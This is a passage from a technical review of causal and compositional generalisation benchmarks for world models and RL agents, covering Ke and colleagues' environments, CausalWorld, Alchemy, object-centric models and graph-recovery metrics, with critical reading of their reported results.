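With the positions fixed, Ke and colleagues could compare different causal graphs among the same five objects and five colours. The table gives ten-step results for three of the model families, all with likelihood training. The last column shows the success rate of the policy that always takes the best immediate action.

| Graph | Score | Autoencoder | Graph network | Modular network | Best immediate action |
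|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | H@1 | 1.5 ± 0.0 | 0.3 ± 0.0 | 2.0 ± 0.3 | – |
| Chain | Targets reached (%) | 22.7 ± 0.9 | 10.0 ± 0.0 | 23.7 ± 0.7 | 38 |
| Full | H@1 | 2.5 ± 0.0 | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 4.2 ± 0.8 | – |
| Full | Targets reached (%) | 24.3 ± 0.6 | 2.0 ± 0.0 | 28.7 ± 0.7 | 24 |
| Collider | H@1 | 15.0 ± 0.8 | 4.0 ± 3.1 | 15.8 ± 0.5 | – |
| Collider | Targets reached (%) | 47.7 ± 9.4 | 35.0 ± 2.8 | 69.7 ± 7.5 | 80 |

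The collider was clearly the easiest graph for all three, even though its final object has a much larger probability table than any object in the chain. Ke and colleagues attribute this to the collider's short causal paths.

But longer chains also make the outcomes more random. Setting one object in a chain or a full graph changes two others on average, and each gets its new colour by chance. Even a model that knew the graph and its tables perfectly would predict fewer states correctly there. The policy in the last column doesn't depend on a learned model, and it still reached only 38% of targets in the chain and 24% in the full graph. A large part of the difference between the graphs therefore comes from the task itself. Ke and colleagues also varied the randomness directly in the chain, and almost all the models ranked better when the outcomes were more predictable.

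Judged against that policy, the models did better than expected from their low ranking scores. The modular network reached 87% as many targets as the policy in the collider and 62% in the chain, and it reached more than the policy did in the full graph. The policy is greedy, so other planners can beat it, although Ke and colleagues call it "optimal".

The number of arrows seems to have mattered little for the two better models, the autoencoder and the modular network. Both did slightly better on the full graph, which has ten arrows, than on the chain, which has four. The graph network did worse on the full graph. These results don't support the common expectation that denser graphs are harder to learn, at least for graphs of this size.

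Reconstruction error is nearly useless for comparing these models because it lies between 0.067 and 0.084 for every model, graph and number of steps. In the chain, for example, the modular network and the graph network both had a one-step error of 0.07, but the modular network reached 38% of one-step targets and the graph network 12%. Like the likelihood loss, reconstruction error gives little weight to the colour of a single object.

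The table omits the variational autoencoder because its results appear to contain a mistake. Its prediction scores for the full graph and the collider are identical in all nine columns, including the spreads. Two separate experiments are very unlikely to produce identical scores, so one row is probably a copy of the other, and it isn't clear which graph the numbers belong to. Its planning results differ between the two graphs but are poor in both, with 5.3% and 2.0% of ten-step targets reached. One other planning result is also suspicious. The "optimal" policy's average reward for ten-step targets in the chain is 0.16, below the 0.36 for random play, even though it reached 38% of the targets and random play reached less than 1%.

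### How far the results favour structured models

Ke and colleagues conclude that models with explicit structure, meaning a separate code for each object, outperform monolithic models in both environments. They also conclude that modularity in particular helps as graphs become larger and more complex.

The best evidence that structure helps planning comes from the FixedUnobserved setting with five blocks. With contrastive training, the graph network and modular network reached 68% and 63% of ten-step targets, while the autoencoder reached 3%. That difference is big even with the large spreads, but this is the most favourable case in the study. Ke and colleagues chose it for the only chart of planning results in the main text of an earlier conference submission. In the published version, the caption of the corresponding chart calls the setting "arbitrary". That term also covers Unobserved,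 where structure made no visible difference to ten-step planning.

Elsewhere, the modular network's advantage is smaller or absent. In the chemistry environment, the autoencoder and the modular network had one-step H@1 scores of 16.9 and 16.9 in the chain, 17.6 and 16.0 in the full graph, and 21.0 and 20.9 in the collider. In planning, the two reached nearly the same share of targets in the chain. The modular network had a modest lead in the full graph and a larger one in the collider, the simplest of the three graphs. If modularity helped most with complex graphs, we would expect a larger lead in the full graph than in the collider.

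The graph network's results count against the general claim about structure. Although it has a separate code for each object, with likelihood training it did much worse than the autoencoder throughout the chemistry environment and in much of block pushing. Ke and colleagues attribute its weaker performance relative to the modular network to the way it handles objects in pairs.

Training is another possible explanation. With five blocks in FixedUnobserved, the graph network reached none of the ten-step targets with likelihood training but 68% with the contrastive loss. The chemistry tables report only likelihood training, although Ke and colleagues' code also includes commands for contrastive training in chemistry. The graph network might have done much better with contrastive training, so we can't tell from the tables whether its design caused the poor results.

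The claim that modular networks cope much better with larger graphs is based on the Observed version of block pushing, but the ten-step results there do not support it. With five blocks, the three contrastive models had H@1 scores of 44.7, 50.1 and 52.4, with overlapping spreads, and none of them could plan. The modular network's score also fell more than the graph network's between the three-block and five-block tests. The one-step results support the claim better. With five blocks, the modular network with adjusted likelihood training reached 41 ± 3% of targets, compared with 36 ± 2% for the autoencoder and 18 ± 6% for the graph network.

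In the earlier submission, Ke and colleagues wrote that graph networks struggle with long causal chains and that modular networks slightly outperform all other models on chains and full graphs. They are more cautious in the published version, where they drop the claim that modular networks do better and say that both kinds of network have difficulty with long chains.

The researchers chose the true causal graphs in these experiments but never compared them with learned ones. The modular network can represent one-way influences, but it is unclear whether it learned the right ones. Its lead in the collider could come from learning which objects affect the final one, from recognising colours more accurately, or from producing codes that were easier for the reward predictor to use.

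## CausalWorld and Alchemy: changing the causal factors of a task

Ke and colleagues could adjust every arrow in their chemistry environment partly because the environment contains little else. CausalWorld and Alchemy, two benchmarks from the same period, put adjustable causes into richer tasks. In CausalWorld, a simulated robot moves blocks, and the experimenter can change the blocks' weight and size and the floor beneath them. In Alchemy, a player transforms stones with potions under rules that change from game to game.

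### Blocks with adjustable properties

Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *CausalWorld*, simulate a three-fingered robot that a laboratory can build for about $5,000. The robot has to fill a goal shape with blocks. The easiest task is to push one block to a marked place, and the hardest involve building large structures. The agent sees either camera images or a list of numbers, such as the positions and speeds of the joints and blocks. (Zayaan S (2025), in *Causal-Symbolic Meta-Learning (CSML)*, gave the same name to an unrelated set of questions about two-dimensional physics.)

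The experimenter can intervene on almost any property, for example by making a block heavier while leaving everything else alone. Each variable has two separate ranges, Space A for training and Space B for testing outside the training range:

| Variable | Space A | Space B |
|---|---|---|
| Block mass | 15–45 g | 45–100 g |
| Block edge length | 5.5–7.5 cm | 7.5–9.5 cm |
| Floor friction | 0.3–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 |
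| Strength of gravity | 7–10 m/s² | 4–7 m/s² |
| Colour (amount of red, green and blue) | 0–0.5 | 0.5–1 |

A researcher can test whether an agent copes with heavier blocks by training it with every variable drawn from Space A, then evaluating it with only the mass drawn from Space B.

The score in every task is the share of the goal shape that the blocks fill. For example, if a 6.5 cm cube ends up 1.3 cm to one side of its goal, the score is 5.2 / 6.5 = 0.8.

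### One protocol from training to test score

Ahmed and colleagues trained agents under three curricula. Curriculum 0 uses the default task in every episode. Curriculum 1 draws a new goal position and orientation from Space A each time. Curriculum 2 draws all the variables from Space A at once.

CausalWorld trained agents with three standard algorithms (PPO, SAC and TD3) on four tasks: pushing a block, picking one up, lifting one over a barrier and stacking two. It used five random seeds for each training setup, for a total of 180 agents. The agents also received a hand-designed reward for steps such as moving the fingers closer to the block, because none had any success without it.

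Each agent then faced 12 test protocols. *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (He, Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) lists them by range and variable. A pose is a position and an orientation.

| Protocol | Range | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | A | Nothing |
| P1 / P2 | A / B | Block mass |
| P3 | A | Block size |
| P4 | A | Starting pose of the block |
| P5 | A | Goal pose |
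| P6 | B | Starting pose and goal pose |
| P7 / P8 | A / B | Both poses and mass |
| P9 | B | Both poses, mass and floor friction |
| P10 / P11 | A / B | Everything |

On P5, an agent that learned to push under curriculum 0 plays 200 ten-second episodes with no further training. At the start of each episode, the program draws a new goal pose from Space A and leaves everything else at its default value. It records the overlap at the last step. An agent that achieved an overlap of 0.9 in 60 episodes and 0 in the other 140 would score 60 × 0.9 / 200 = 0.27. Ahmed and colleagues then average the scores of the five agents with different seeds.

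In the real experiment, agents from curriculum 0 did well on the default task but poorly in P5. The goal had never moved during training, so they could ignore it without losing reward, much as CoinRun agents could ignore the coin. Agents from curriculum 1 handled new goals well.

Both groups also coped with new starting poses in P4, although the block had always started in the same place during training. Ahmed and colleagues think this is because the agents had pushed the block to many places in training and so had practised moving it from all of them.

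Agents trained on curriculum 2 learned nothing useful about pushing. They may have needed more training, or there may be no single strategy that works for every combination of values. Agents trained on the other two curricula learned the single-block tasks. No agent learned to stack two blocks, and scores below 0.5 suggest that the agents only pushed the lower block into place.

Ahmed and colleagues chart the effects of mass, size and friction but don't discuss them, and the effects would be hard to interpret. Mass never changed under curricula 0 and 1, so even the Space A masses in P1 were new to those agents. Only curriculum 2 exposed agents to the whole of Space A, and those agents never learned to push. The baselines therefore don't show whether an agent that has mastered a range of light blocks can also handle heavier ones, although the two ranges make it possible to test this.

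Most of the Space B protocols also change several variables at once, and only P2 changes a single one. If an agent from curriculum 1 does worse in P6 than in P5, for example, the reason could be the new goals, the new starting poses or both.

Even a clear drop in performance with heavier blocks would be weak evidence that an agent lacked causal knowledge. The agents could not observe mass or friction, and their policies were small networks without memory. They could correct a block's position as they went, but they could not remember how far it slid after a push and use that to estimate its mass.

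### Potions with new effects in every game

Wang, King and colleagues (2021) made this kind of experimenting the main point of their benchmark, *Alchemy*. The player has three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron. Dipping a stone in a potion uses up the potion and may change the stone's size, colour or shape. Each stone displays its value of −3, −1, 1 or 15 points, which the player earns by putting the stone in the cauldron.

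An episode consists of ten one-minute rounds, called trials. The rules, which Wang and colleagues call the *chemistry*, stay the same within an episode but change for the next one, so the player must relearn what each potion does.

Behind the stone's appearance are three hidden coordinates, each either −1 or 1, which place the stone at one corner of a cube. A potion moves it along one edge by changing one coordinate. The value of a stone depends on the sum of its coordinates:

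R(c) = 15 if c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 3, and otherwise R(c) = c₁ + c₂ + c₃

A stone at (−1, −1, 1) is worth −1. A potion that raises the first coordinate takes it to (1, −1, 1), where it is worth 1. A second potion that raises the middle coordinate takes it to (1, 1, 1), where it is worth 15.

In three quarters of episodes, some edges of the cube are missing. For example, a potion may be able to change a stone's first coordinate only when its third is 1. That potion has no effect on a stone at (−1, 1, −1) until another potion raises the third coordinate to 1.

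Some rules hold in every episode. The six potion colours form three fixed pairs with opposite effects, so if green makes stones larger, red makes them smaller. A player who knows this only has to test one potion from each pair. The pairing reduces the number of ways to match colours to effects from 6! = 720 to 6 × 4 × 2 = 48. There are also 32 ways to match the coordinates to appearances and 109 possible patterns of edges, so there are 48 × 32 × 109 = 167,424 chemistries in total.

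A good player therefore has to learn the permanent rules over many episodes, and use them within each episode to work out the current chemistry quickly. Learning the rules, which makes later learning faster, is called *meta-learning*.

### How the agents compared with an ideal observer

Because Wang and colleagues know exactly how the program generates chemistries, they could build a player that reasons about them almost perfectly. This *ideal observer* starts with all the possible chemistries and rules out those that conflict with what it has seen. It then searches the available actions and their possible outcomes for the action with the highest expected score at the end of the trial. It doesn't plan across trials, but one trial usually reveals most of the chemistry anyway.

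Two other players provide reference scores. An *oracle* knows the chemistry from the start. A *random heuristic* dips a stone in random potions until the stone is worth 15 points, then moves on to the next. The table gives average scores over 1,000 episodes, and the last column rescales them so that the heuristic is 0% and the ideal observer is 100%.

| Player | Score | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
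| Oracle | 288.5 ± 1.5 | 103% |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 ± 1.6 | 100% |
| V-MPO, pixels | 156.2 ± 1.6 | 8% |
| V-MPO, symbolic input | 155.4 ± 1.6 | 7% |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 ± 1.5 | 0% |
| IMPALA, pixels | 140.2 ± 1.5 | −4% |

V-MPO and IMPALA are reinforcement learning agents with a memory that lasts the whole episode. Both trained on more than four million episodes of the pixel version of Alchemy, after first training on an easier version with a fixed chemistry. Even so, they did about as well as an agent that dips stones into potions at random.

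The oracle beats the ideal observer by only four points, so having to discover the chemistry barely lowers a competent player's score. In the symbolic version, the agent receives a list of the stones and potions and only has to choose a stone and where to put it. V-MPO did no better on this version after training on a billion episodes, so problems with perception or motor control don't explain the agents' low scores either.

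The ideal observer uses fewer potions in the last trial than in the first because it no longer needs to experiment, but Wang and colleagues found that V-MPO's potion use didn't fall. V-MPO's dips had revealed enough for the ideal observer to work out most of the chemistry, but V-MPO didn't use this information. A model of a player who doesn't know that potions come in opposite pairs also fitted V-MPO's choices better than a model of one who does.

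The researchers gave V-MPO extra information to find out what limited its performance. In the symbolic version, it performed very close to the ideal observer when given the true chemistry. It also improved greatly when given the ideal observer's list of chemistries that were still possible. V-MPO could evidently use the rules when they were provided.

In the pixel version, the same information helped less. The symbolic list of stones and potions made no difference by itself, but together with the chemistry it brought the score close to the ideal observer's. V-MPO apparently had trouble connecting the rules to the objects in the image.

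The most surprising improvement came when Wang and colleagues trained V-MPO to predict how many stones and potions of each kind were present, or which chemistry was in force, in addition to training it on reward. In the symbolic version, the agent then performed close to the ideal observer, even though it received no extra information at test time. The network could therefore learn to discover the chemistry, and its original failure was at least partly due to how it was trained.

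### Changing values and changing rules

CausalWorld mostly changes values while keeping the physics fixed. A heavier block takes more force to move, but force, mass and friction still combine in the same way. Alchemy changes the rules within a fixed family, so a green potion may make stones larger in one episode and turn them blue in the next. An agent therefore has to relearn what the potions do in each episode, but it can reuse what it knows about the permanent rules.

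A low score is also clearer evidence of failure in Alchemy than in CausalWorld. Alchemy's ideal observer shows that a much higher score is possible. Nobody knows how well the best memoryless policy would do in CausalWorld when every variable changes, so a low score there may partly reflect an impossible task.

Ke and colleagues object that Alchemy gives experimenters only limited control of the causal structure, but they don't explain what the limits are. The objection is hard to assess partly because "causal graph" can mean two things here. Wang and colleagues use the term for the cube, whose corners are states of one stone. More usually, the nodes of a causal graph are variables. Here those would be the three coordinates, with an arrow from one to another wherever the first determines whether a potion can change the second.

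Counted this way, Alchemy has more variety than the objection implies. The program allows only patterns in which a stone can reach every corner, which rules out loops of arrows. This leaves all 25 acyclic graphs on three variables: one with no arrows, six with one, twelve with two and six with three. Each arrow has two versions, because the controlling coordinate may have to be either −1 or 1. The total is 1 + 6 × 2 + 12 × 4 + 6 × 8 = 109, the number of edge patterns that Wang and colleagues report.

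Ke and colleagues are still right that the control is limited. Alchemy always has three coordinates, so researchers can't use it to study how performance changes as the graph grows. The arrows also only determine which changes are possible. Raising the third coordinate may allow a potion to change the first, but it doesn't change the first by itself. In Ke and colleagues' colour chain, one action can change four other objects, but Alchemy has no such chain of effects.

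Ke and colleagues' environments are narrow in other ways. Their models learned from random actions in an environment with a fixed graph, so they never had to choose an experiment or work out new rules from a few observations. Their design is better for studying how a graph's size and shape affect learning, while Alchemy is a better test of whether an agent can discover how an unfamiliar system works and use what it finds.

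### Results from 2025 and 2026

Performance has clearly improved on the symbolic version of Alchemy. *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024) turned the game into text. A revised version of the study tested four language models, three of them released in 2025, with no training on the task. Without any help, Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly better than the random heuristic, as did o4-mini by a smaller margin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4o did not do significantly better.

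Sawyer and colleagues write that the original reinforcement learning agents had not significantly beaten the heuristic. Symbolic V-MPO beat it by 9.7 points, more than four times the standard error of the difference, so the lead was probably real. But it was tiny compared with the 139 points between the heuristic and the ideal observer.

Telling the models the permanent rules greatly raised the scores of Claude, o4-mini and ChatGPT-4o, and slightly raised Gemini's. Asking for a written summary after each trial also helped all four, though less. With summaries, every model except o4-mini improved significantly between the first trial and the last five. Improvement between trials can be a misleading measure, however. Without help, Gemini showed none, partly because it already did well in the first trial.

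In another test, the chemistry changed without warning after ten trials. Gemini and Claude recovered fully when they were given summaries and some of the permanent rules, but their performance fell sharply without this help. ChatGPT-4o had learned the first chemistry well but did no better than the heuristic after the change, so learning one set of rules did not guarantee that a model would adapt when the rules changed.

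Each condition had only ten episodes, so small differences between models mean little. The models' training data may also have included Alchemy's permanent rules, since the game had been public since 2021, but it could not have revealed which chemistry the models would get. Much stronger models have come out since, so these results are probably a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, use symbolic Alchemy to study experimentation without any points for stones. Their agent earns a reward for each observation that makes later ones easier to predict:

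r_t = Σ_{t′>t} [log ρ(s_{t′} | h_{t′}) − log ρ(s_{t′} | h_{t′} without s_t)]

Here ρ is the probability that a trained sequence model gives to a later observation s_{t′}, and h_{t′} is the history before it. If seeing green's effect raises the probability of correctly predicting red's from 1/6 to 1, the reward increases by log 6, or about 1.8. Pure noise adds nothing on average, because seeing it doesn't improve later predictions, although an agent rewarded only for surprise would seek it out.

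Elmoznino and colleagues report that this kind of reward can train policies that explore optimally in controlled settings. Their results concern how well an agent gathers information, so they can't be compared with the ideal observer's 284 points. Neither of these newer studies uses the pixel version.

Progress on CausalWorld is harder to judge because later researchers have used it for different purposes. *Exploring CausalWorld* (2024) was, to its authors' knowledge, the first work to use the benchmark mainly to study transfer and curricula. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) reduces the task to touching a target with one finger before touching any other object, using images alone. *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores causal graphs recovered from CausalWorld scenes. The scores from these papers cannot be compared directly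 with the 2020 baselines.

Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, come closest to the original purpose by changing the physics of the pushing task, but they test a world model's predictions instead of a policy. They run the simulator twice from the same saved state, with a different command to the robot's joints each time. Their model learns from images to predict how the two outcomes differ. The comparison model trains on the same images but treats each outcome as a separate example.

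When the block's mass and the friction changed, the new method's error in predicting the effect of a command was 20.3% lower than the comparison model's. This test also removed a link between a visual cue and the outcome, so the gain may not come entirely from handling the new physics better. When the researchers reversed the cue and left the physics unchanged, the error was only 3.9% lower.

Despite this improvement, the model's error in predicting what would actually happen next was more than 50% higher than the comparison model's. Resani and Shi avoided this by training an ordinary model first and adding the new objective afterwards, which still reduced the error in predicted effects by about 13% under changed physics. They did not test whether the better predictions helped the robot push blocks to their goals.

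## Familiar objects in new combinations

A compositional test uses only objects, properties and rules that occurred in training, but combines them in new ways. CausalWorld and Alchemy instead change an object's properties or the rules it follows.

### Predicting an unseen pair

Suppose toys come in five shapes and five colours, making 25 combinations, and a robot gives each toy the same push. Each toy slides a distance equal to a number set by its colour plus a number set by its shape.

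| Colour | Adds | Shape | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10 cm | Cube | 2 cm |
| Green | 20 cm | Cylinder | 4 cm |
| Blue | 30 cm | Cone | 6 cm |
| Yellow | 40 cm | Ring | 8 cm |
| Purple | 50 cm | Ball | 10 cm |

We hold out five pairs, including the purple ball, with each colour and each shape appearing in exactly one. We train on the other 20, so the model still sees every colour on four shapes.

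A model that memorises pairs has no entry for the purple ball. If it falls back on the average of the four balls it has seen, it predicts 35 cm. A model that learns separate factors can use three training pairs. The purple cube slides 52 cm and the red cube 12 cm, so purple adds 40 cm more than red. The red ball slides 20 cm, so the purple ball should slide 60 cm, which is correct. Both models predict the training pairs perfectly, so only the held-out pairs distinguish them.

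The second model can still fail for two reasons. First, if training contained only five pairs, with each shape always in its own colour, no amount of data would show whether colour or shape mattered. Second, the sum might be the wrong rule. If purple paint made balls sticky, a purple ball would stop short, and the model could not learn this from the other 20 pairs.

### New sets of objects from a library

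*Toward Compositional Generalization in Object-Oriented World Modeling* (Zhao, Kong and colleagues, 2022) tests models on new combinations of whole objects. Each scene in its environment, Object Library, contains five objects chosen from a library of 5, 10, 20 or 30. The models train on 1,000 episodes from 100 scenes, then predict what happens in 10,000 new episodes whose sets of objects did not occur in training, although each object did. A library of 20 objects allows 15,504 different sets, so the training scenes cover less than 1% of them. A library of five allows only one set, so no test set can be new and those results measure ordinary prediction.

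In the Shapes version, each object can move north, south, east or west. In Rush Hour, the objects are triangular cars that move relative to the direction they face, so "right" moves a south-facing car west. Each action belongs to a particular object in the library, but the images have no labels. A model therefore has to learn which action moves which object, a problem that Zhao and colleagues call *action binding*.

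The table gives mean reciprocal rank, multiplied by 100, for predictions five steps ahead in Shapes. C-SWM is the graph network that Ke and colleagues also tested.

| Model | Training scenes, 20 objects | New scenes, 5 objects | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-SWM, one code per library object | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | out of memory |
| C-SWM, five codes | 100 | 99.9 | 43.7 | 32.2 | 29.4 |
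| C-SWM, five codes that each receive every action | 96.1 | 85.0 | 26.8 | 22.7 | 24.3 |
| Network without shared object parts | 41.5 | 61.8 | 55.0 | 11.2 | 7.6 |
| MONet, one code per library object, no action binding | 84.8 | 2.0 | 20.2 | 55.9 | out of memory |
| HOWM, five codes with learned action binding | 98.0 | 92.3 | 84.2 | 75.1 | 81.8 |

The five-code C-SWM has a separate code for each object in the scene. It predicts almost perfectly in training scenes, but with a library of 20 objects its score falls from 100 to 32.2 when the same objects appear in new sets. Zhao and colleagues explain that it can memorise which action goes with which code in each training scene, which does not help in a new one. Reserving a code for every library object solves the problem, because the codes and the actions then have the same fixed order. However, this takes a lot of memory, and exceeded the 10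 GB limit with 30 objects.

HOWM, the researchers' own model, instead learns the link between actions and codes. In Rush Hour with 20 cars, it scored 65.3, compared with 13.7 for C-SWM with five codes and 99.8 for C-SWM with one code per library object. An appendix swaps HOWM's results for the two environments, but with libraries of 10 or 20 objects it comes second whichever version is correct. The researchers trained HOWM on the best of several object detectors, because at those library sizes a third to a half of the detectors were likely to miss some objects.

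This test covers only a small part of causal knowledge, namely which object each action moves. Zhao and colleagues filtered out collisions so that an object moved in 90% of the recorded steps. A model could therefore score well having learned almost nothing about how objects affect one another.

### The next image under a hidden rule

Kim, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Imagine the Unseen World*, recombine the properties of objects and make the objects depend on each other. Their Systematic Visual Imagination Benchmark has no actions. A model sees an image of two objects and has to produce the next image, which follows from a rule that stays the same throughout a task. There are four rules:

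- The objects swap shapes.
- Each object's new shape depends on both old shapes.
- Each object's new colour depends on its own shape, and its new size on the other object's colour.
- The last rule works like the third, but the results also depend on which quarter of the image the object is in.

Under the first rule, a small blue square and a large orange star become a small blue star and a large orange square.

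The simplest of the benchmark's three visual worlds has four shapes, four colours and four sizes, which makes 64 combinations. Four "core" combinations together include each shape, colour and size once. Kim and colleagues reserve 12 of the other 60 for testing and add a fraction, α, of the remaining 48 to the core for training. In the Hard, Medium and Easy splits, α is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so training includes about 14, 23 and 33 combinations. Each split has 64,000 training episodes, and there are 8,000 test episodes.

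When α is 0, every model fails, for the same reason as in the toy example with five pairs. If every square is blue and small, a model can't determine whether the neighbour's new shape comes from the square's shape, colour or size.

The main score is LPIPS, which compares the predicted and true images using features from a pre-trained image classifier. Lower scores mean closer matches. LPIPS tracks human judgements of similarity better than pixel error does. The table shows averages over the four rules. The oracle receives the true list of properties instead of the first image.

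| Model | Flat shapes, Easy | Flat shapes, Hard | Plain 3D, Easy | Plain 3D, Hard | Textured 3D, Easy | Textured 3D, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.064 | 0.268 | 0.059 | 0.218 | 0.294 | 0.321 |
| Vision transformer | 0.008 | 0.233 | 0.058 | 0.215 | 0.253 | 0.295 |
| Variational autoencoder with a transition model | 0.128 | 0.241 | 0.076 | 0.188 | 0.382 | 0.375 |
| Object codes with a transition model | 0.053 | 0.183 | 0.060 | 0.114 | 0.343 | 0.359 |
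| Oracle | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.141 | 0.140 |

Object codes helped most when the training data contained few combinations and the images were fairly simple. In the plain 3D world, the object-based model had about half the vision transformer's error on the Hard split and less than half on Medium (0.053 against 0.126), although Kim and colleagues say in their summary that the transformer did better on Medium. On the Easy split with flat shapes, the transformer did much better, even though nothing in its design separates objects. In the textured world, the object-based model did worse than the transformer on every split, probably because it could not pick out the objects properly.

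The object-based model's error also varied by rule, which the averages do not show. On the Medium split with flat shapes, it did well on the two rules that change shape, with errors of 0.021 and 0.028. On the third rule, which changes colour and size, its error was 0.154, compared with 0.013 for the transformer. Representing objects separately did not ensure that the model learned which property of one object affects the other.

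Kim and colleagues began with 16 candidate rules and kept four that the oracle handled well and the other models found hard, which partly explains the size of the oracle's lead. The split also restricts only the first image of each episode, so swapping shapes can produce a reserved combination in the second. The object-based model's encoder trained on both images and may have seen these combinations, while the transformer's encoder saw only the first image. The variational autoencoder also trained on both images, and the object-based model beat it in every world and on every split, so that result is better evidence for object codes than the comparison with the transformer.

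### When recombination tests causal knowledge

A new pairing of colour and shape can test either recognition or knowledge of a mechanism, depending on whether colour affects how objects move. Suppose a robot has pushed red cubes and blue balls and is then given a blue cube. If colour has no effect on movement, the right push is the same as for a red cube, and a robot that fails has probably not recognised the cube. If blue objects are heavier, as in some versions of Ke and colleagues' block world, the robot has to combine what it has learned about blue objects with what it has learned about cubes.

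Kim and colleagues' benchmark tests recognition and rule use at once. In the shape-swapping task, a model has to recognise an unfamiliar blue star and apply the rule that shape, not colour, passes to the other object. The oracle helps separate the two abilities because it never has to recognise anything. It came close to solving the Hard split in the two simpler worlds, so the training data were enough to learn the rules there. The other models' errors came at least partly from failing to extract the properties from the images.

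Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, tested only perception. Their models answer questions about still images, so nothing in the scene affects anything else. The researchers reserved a fifth of the possible objects for testing and made successive training sets harder by roughly halving the number of different objects each time. They compared DINOv2, a pre-trained vision model that represents an image patch by patch, with a version that regroups its output into seven object codes.

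When a small network answered the questions, using object codes instead of patches raised accuracy on the hardest split of one dataset from 50.0% to 55.6%. With a larger network, the two scored about the same on that split, at 55.4% and 55.5%, and patches did better on the easiest split, at 85.4% compared with 82.5%. Object codes are therefore most useful when variety in the training data or computing power is limited. Even a network given the true properties of every object did notably worse on new combinations as the training data became less varied. It could still learn patterns that held only for the combinations it had seen.

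### Robots with more objects and new sequences

In *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025) test whether such a model helps an agent act. Their system, FIOC-WM, divides the scene into objects, separates each object's fixed properties from its changing ones, and learns which objects are interacting at each moment. One policy then chooses the next interaction, such as one between the arm and the kettle, and another carries it out.

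The table gives percentage success rates in simulated robot tasks. EIT also represents objects separately but has no world model. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 have world models that don't divide the scene into objects.

| Test | Further training | FIOC-WM | EIT | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing and switching, new colours | None | 91 ± 5 | 92 ± 4 | 90 ± 7 | 95 ± 2 |
| Pushing three blocks after training on two | None | 86 ± 10 | 83 ± 2 | 81 ± 12 | 79 ± 8 |
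| Pushing and switching in one task | None | 81 ± 6 | 73 ± 8 | 66 ± 10 | 65 ± 13 |
| Familiar kitchen steps in a new sequence | 200,000 steps | 73 ± 6 | 65 ± 18 | 59 ± 9 | 62 ± 8 |
| Another set of household objects, seven instead of five | 1 million steps | 70 ± 9 | 65 ± 8 | 58 ± 12 | 63 ± 14 |

FIOC-WM leads the best baseline by 3 to 8 points in the last four rows, but the spreads overlap in each. The last two of these rows are not zero-shot tests. FIOC-WM does not lead in the first row, where the change of colour tests only recognition, although Feng and colleagues write that it consistently beats the baselines in all generalisation tasks.

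A separate experiment gives clearer support for dividing scenes into objects. After training with three objects, FIOC-WM, EIT, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 all scored between 93% and 97% with that number. With eight objects, FIOC-WM succeeded 70% of the time and EIT 62%, compared with 53% for TD-MPC2 and 44% for DreamerV3.

The evidence for the learned interactions is weaker. When Feng and colleagues replaced them with a model in which every object always affects every other, success fell by 18 points both with the new household objects (from 70% to 52%) and on the original task. The interactions therefore seem to help in general, with no extra benefit for new combinations. The training data mattered even more. FIOC-WM's world model had learned from episodes played by already trained DreamerV3 policies. When it learned from random actions instead, success on the new set was 48%, below all three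 baselines.

An object-based agent can get good results on tests that don't involve new combinations of objects. In *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026) report faster learning and better final performance. They say that "causality" in their title means dependency between the network's codes, not causal inference.

### Why separate objects are not enough

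*World Models* (2026), a survey, states that object-based representations support generalisation to new configurations of objects but assume that a scene divides cleanly into objects. Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, found that the benefit extends to new combinations of an object's properties, on which models designed to separate properties but not objects had largely failed. There is good evidence that object codes help, but the five-code C-SWM failed on new sets of objects despite having them, and the vision transformer succeeded on the easiest images without them.

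Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026) prove in *Relational Structural Causal Models* that, without added assumptions, data from some combinations of objects never determine what happens in an unseen combination. This holds even if the learner knows every object and how the objects are related, so a better encoder cannot remove the limit.

In one example, a car should brake when a traffic signal tells pedestrians to walk, but the driver disobeys this rule 20% of the time. Each car in the training scenes has at most one signal, so "brake if any signal says walk" and "brake if an odd number of signals say walk" fit these scenes equally well. If a car then faces two signals that both say walk, with nobody crossing, the probability of braking is 0.8 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second.

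The design of an object-based model determines which of such rules it uses. FIOC-WM, for example, adds up the effects of all the objects that interact with a given object. Adding would fail for the car, which brakes with a probability of 0.2 without a signal. One signal raises this by 0.6, so two signals would give an impossible probability of 1.4. Object Library mostly avoids the problem because its objects rarely affect one another.

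Ejaz and Bareinboim address this problem by stating the assumptions explicitly in a graph that shows which properties affect which others when two objects stand in a given relation. A network built on this idea outperformed models without relations in simulated traffic scenes. A benchmark designer can also include some cars with two signals in the training data and save other arrangements of two signals for the test. Otherwise, a model may predict wrongly even if it learned everything it could from the training scenes.

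## Scoring a causal graph recovered from pixels

Ke and colleagues' models had no explicit causal graph to score, but other researchers have since trained models that output one. Some receive the true state variables, such as each object's position and colour, while others must infer them from images.

### Counting the wrong arrows

The *structural Hamming distance* (SHD) is the number of arrows you would have to add, remove or reverse to turn a model's graph into the true graph, so a perfect graph has a distance of 0. If the true graph is A → B → C and a model outputs A → B, C → B and A → C, the distance is 2, because C → B needs to be reversed and A → C removed.

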